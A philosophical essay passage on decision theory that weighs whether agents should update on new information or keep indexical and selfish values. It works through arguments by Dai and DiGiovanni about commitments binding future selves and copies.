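In March 2024, in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai considered an agent who expects her future self to act against her present preferences, either because that self will have indexical values or because it will update on what it learns. She could commit to a particular policy, but her future self may have more computing power and be better at working out what to do. Dai thought she should instead give up both updating and indexical values, and leave the details to her future self. If many agents are in this situation and can make this change, most agents at most times will descend from agents who made it, or from agents whose makers built them that way. He found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody would be doing it.

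DiGiovanni, who defends updating for agents who haven't committed themselves, agreed that an agent in this position should change herself. But he thought she should lock in the beliefs she has when she does, including everything she has already learned. Dai then suggested that updating might be right for people with indexical values, and that we may be among the few who have them. He then faced a similar puzzle about why so few agents would have such values if it was right for us to have them.

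Dai also questioned why the change should start from a person's present beliefs. Suppose you resolve today that if you ever become convinced of updateless reasoning, you will apply it from today's point of view. If you are later convinced, you might think you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea. Dai asked why you shouldn't correct this accident of history and act as if you had. Another participant asked whether anyone would really want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to fix their values forever.

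DiGiovanni answered that most future agents won't update because their predecessors bound them not to. He has no such predecessors, so it isn't surprising that his best choice differs from what most of them do. A hypothetical earlier self, choosing a plan before knowing who he would be, might call his updating a mistake, but DiGiovanni isn't deciding from that point of view.

How common a preference becomes proves little by itself about whether it is reasonable. Most dairy cows are docile because farmers bred them to be, but this doesn't show that a wild ox is wrong to resist. Selection can also favour selfishness. A reader of Dai's 2011 essay imagined agents with random preferences, each able to spend effort raising or lowering its own or others' chances of survival. In this scenario, the survivors after a few generations are mostly agents who look after themselves. Small groups whose members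 help one another may also survive for a while, but they tend to break down when a member dies or someone helps the wrong agent. Whether selfish agents become rare therefore depends on whether agents can rewrite themselves, as well as on whether selfishness is reasonable.

### Whether the copy is making a mistake

Dai's argument is more persuasive without the numbers. The agent would remove her copies' selfishness if she could, and the copies remember being her. If a copy who can take 1 from the other is still selfish only because nobody could change her, she might seem to be acting on a defect she recognised yesterday.

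*Coherent Care*, a 2026 essay defending updateless reasoning, gives the best reason to think that selfish preferences don't survive reflection. It describes an agent as a collection of parts and decisions that serve related purposes, as an animal's heart pumps blood and its teeth suit its food. These parts don't normally work against one another, so good advice to them "should not suggest infighting". If the two copies are parts of one agent, advising one to take 1 at a cost of 10 to the other seems to suggest just that.

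But the essay's suggested test for such conflict doesn't count against taking 1. Under this test, decisions conflict if some alternative would be better by the preferences at one decision point and no worse by those at any other. Two copies who refuse each other favours fail the test, because both would gain from an exchange. A copy who takes 1 passes, since declining would leave her worse off by her own preferences. The essay also allows that an agent's decisions might reasonably serve somewhat different goals, and that an agent may refuse the counterfactual mugger because it wants its gains in the real world. Its author hasn't fully worked out this part of the view.

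The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes a similar distinction. It treats inconsistency over time as puzzling when a person's choices badly serve her large, continuing concerns. If she has changed so much that no such concerns remain, inconsistency may be inevitable. Copy-altruists clearly still share a concern after the copying. Selfish copies would all say they care about "me", as the agent did, but each would now mean a different person.

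In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni gives the best reason to reject the inference. He again relies on time-slice rationality, which treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers. The earlier self should bind the later self if she can. But merely intending the later self to do something doesn't oblige the later self to do it, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it.

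He illustrates this with a traveller in the desert who can get a lift only if the driver expects payment in the city. The traveller would gladly set up a costly device to force himself to pay. Carlsmith wonders why he doesn't skip the device and pay when he arrives. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother, who values his life as much as he does, wouldn't burn $5 in the city to meet the driver's demand. She shares her son's goal, but he is already safe, so burning the money can't help him.

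In that example, the two people want the same thing and differ only in what they know. Selfish copies differ in what they want as well, so DiGiovanni's argument is stronger in their case. The copy can agree that the agent's plan was good for the agent and still ask why she should follow it now.

A defender of the plan can reply that the copy has learned nothing that the agent failed to foresee. The agent knew that one copy would be able to take 1, and had already decided that this copy should decline. The copy has learned only that she is the one who can take it. But a selfish copy thinks that this is what matters. Saying that it shouldn't affect her choice assumes that she shouldn't be selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

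We can't settle whether selfish preferences survive reflection by asking which agents do better. *How to not do decision theory backwards* points out that people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about what doing better means. Copy-altruists get 1 each. The selfish evidential reasoner who takes gets 2, and her copy gets −9. Getting 1 each is better for an agent who might become either copy, but the copy who takes is better off with 2.

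The inference therefore works only for copies who still share the agent's goals. A copy-altruist who departs from the plan without good reason fails by her own standards, but a selfish copy who takes the 1 does not. Dai and DiGiovanni would give the agent much the same advice, which is to make the change before she is copied. DiGiovanni also warns that people may overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them. If the agent merely resolves that her copies will be kind to each other, the copy who can take the 1 will remember the resolution but can still ignore it.
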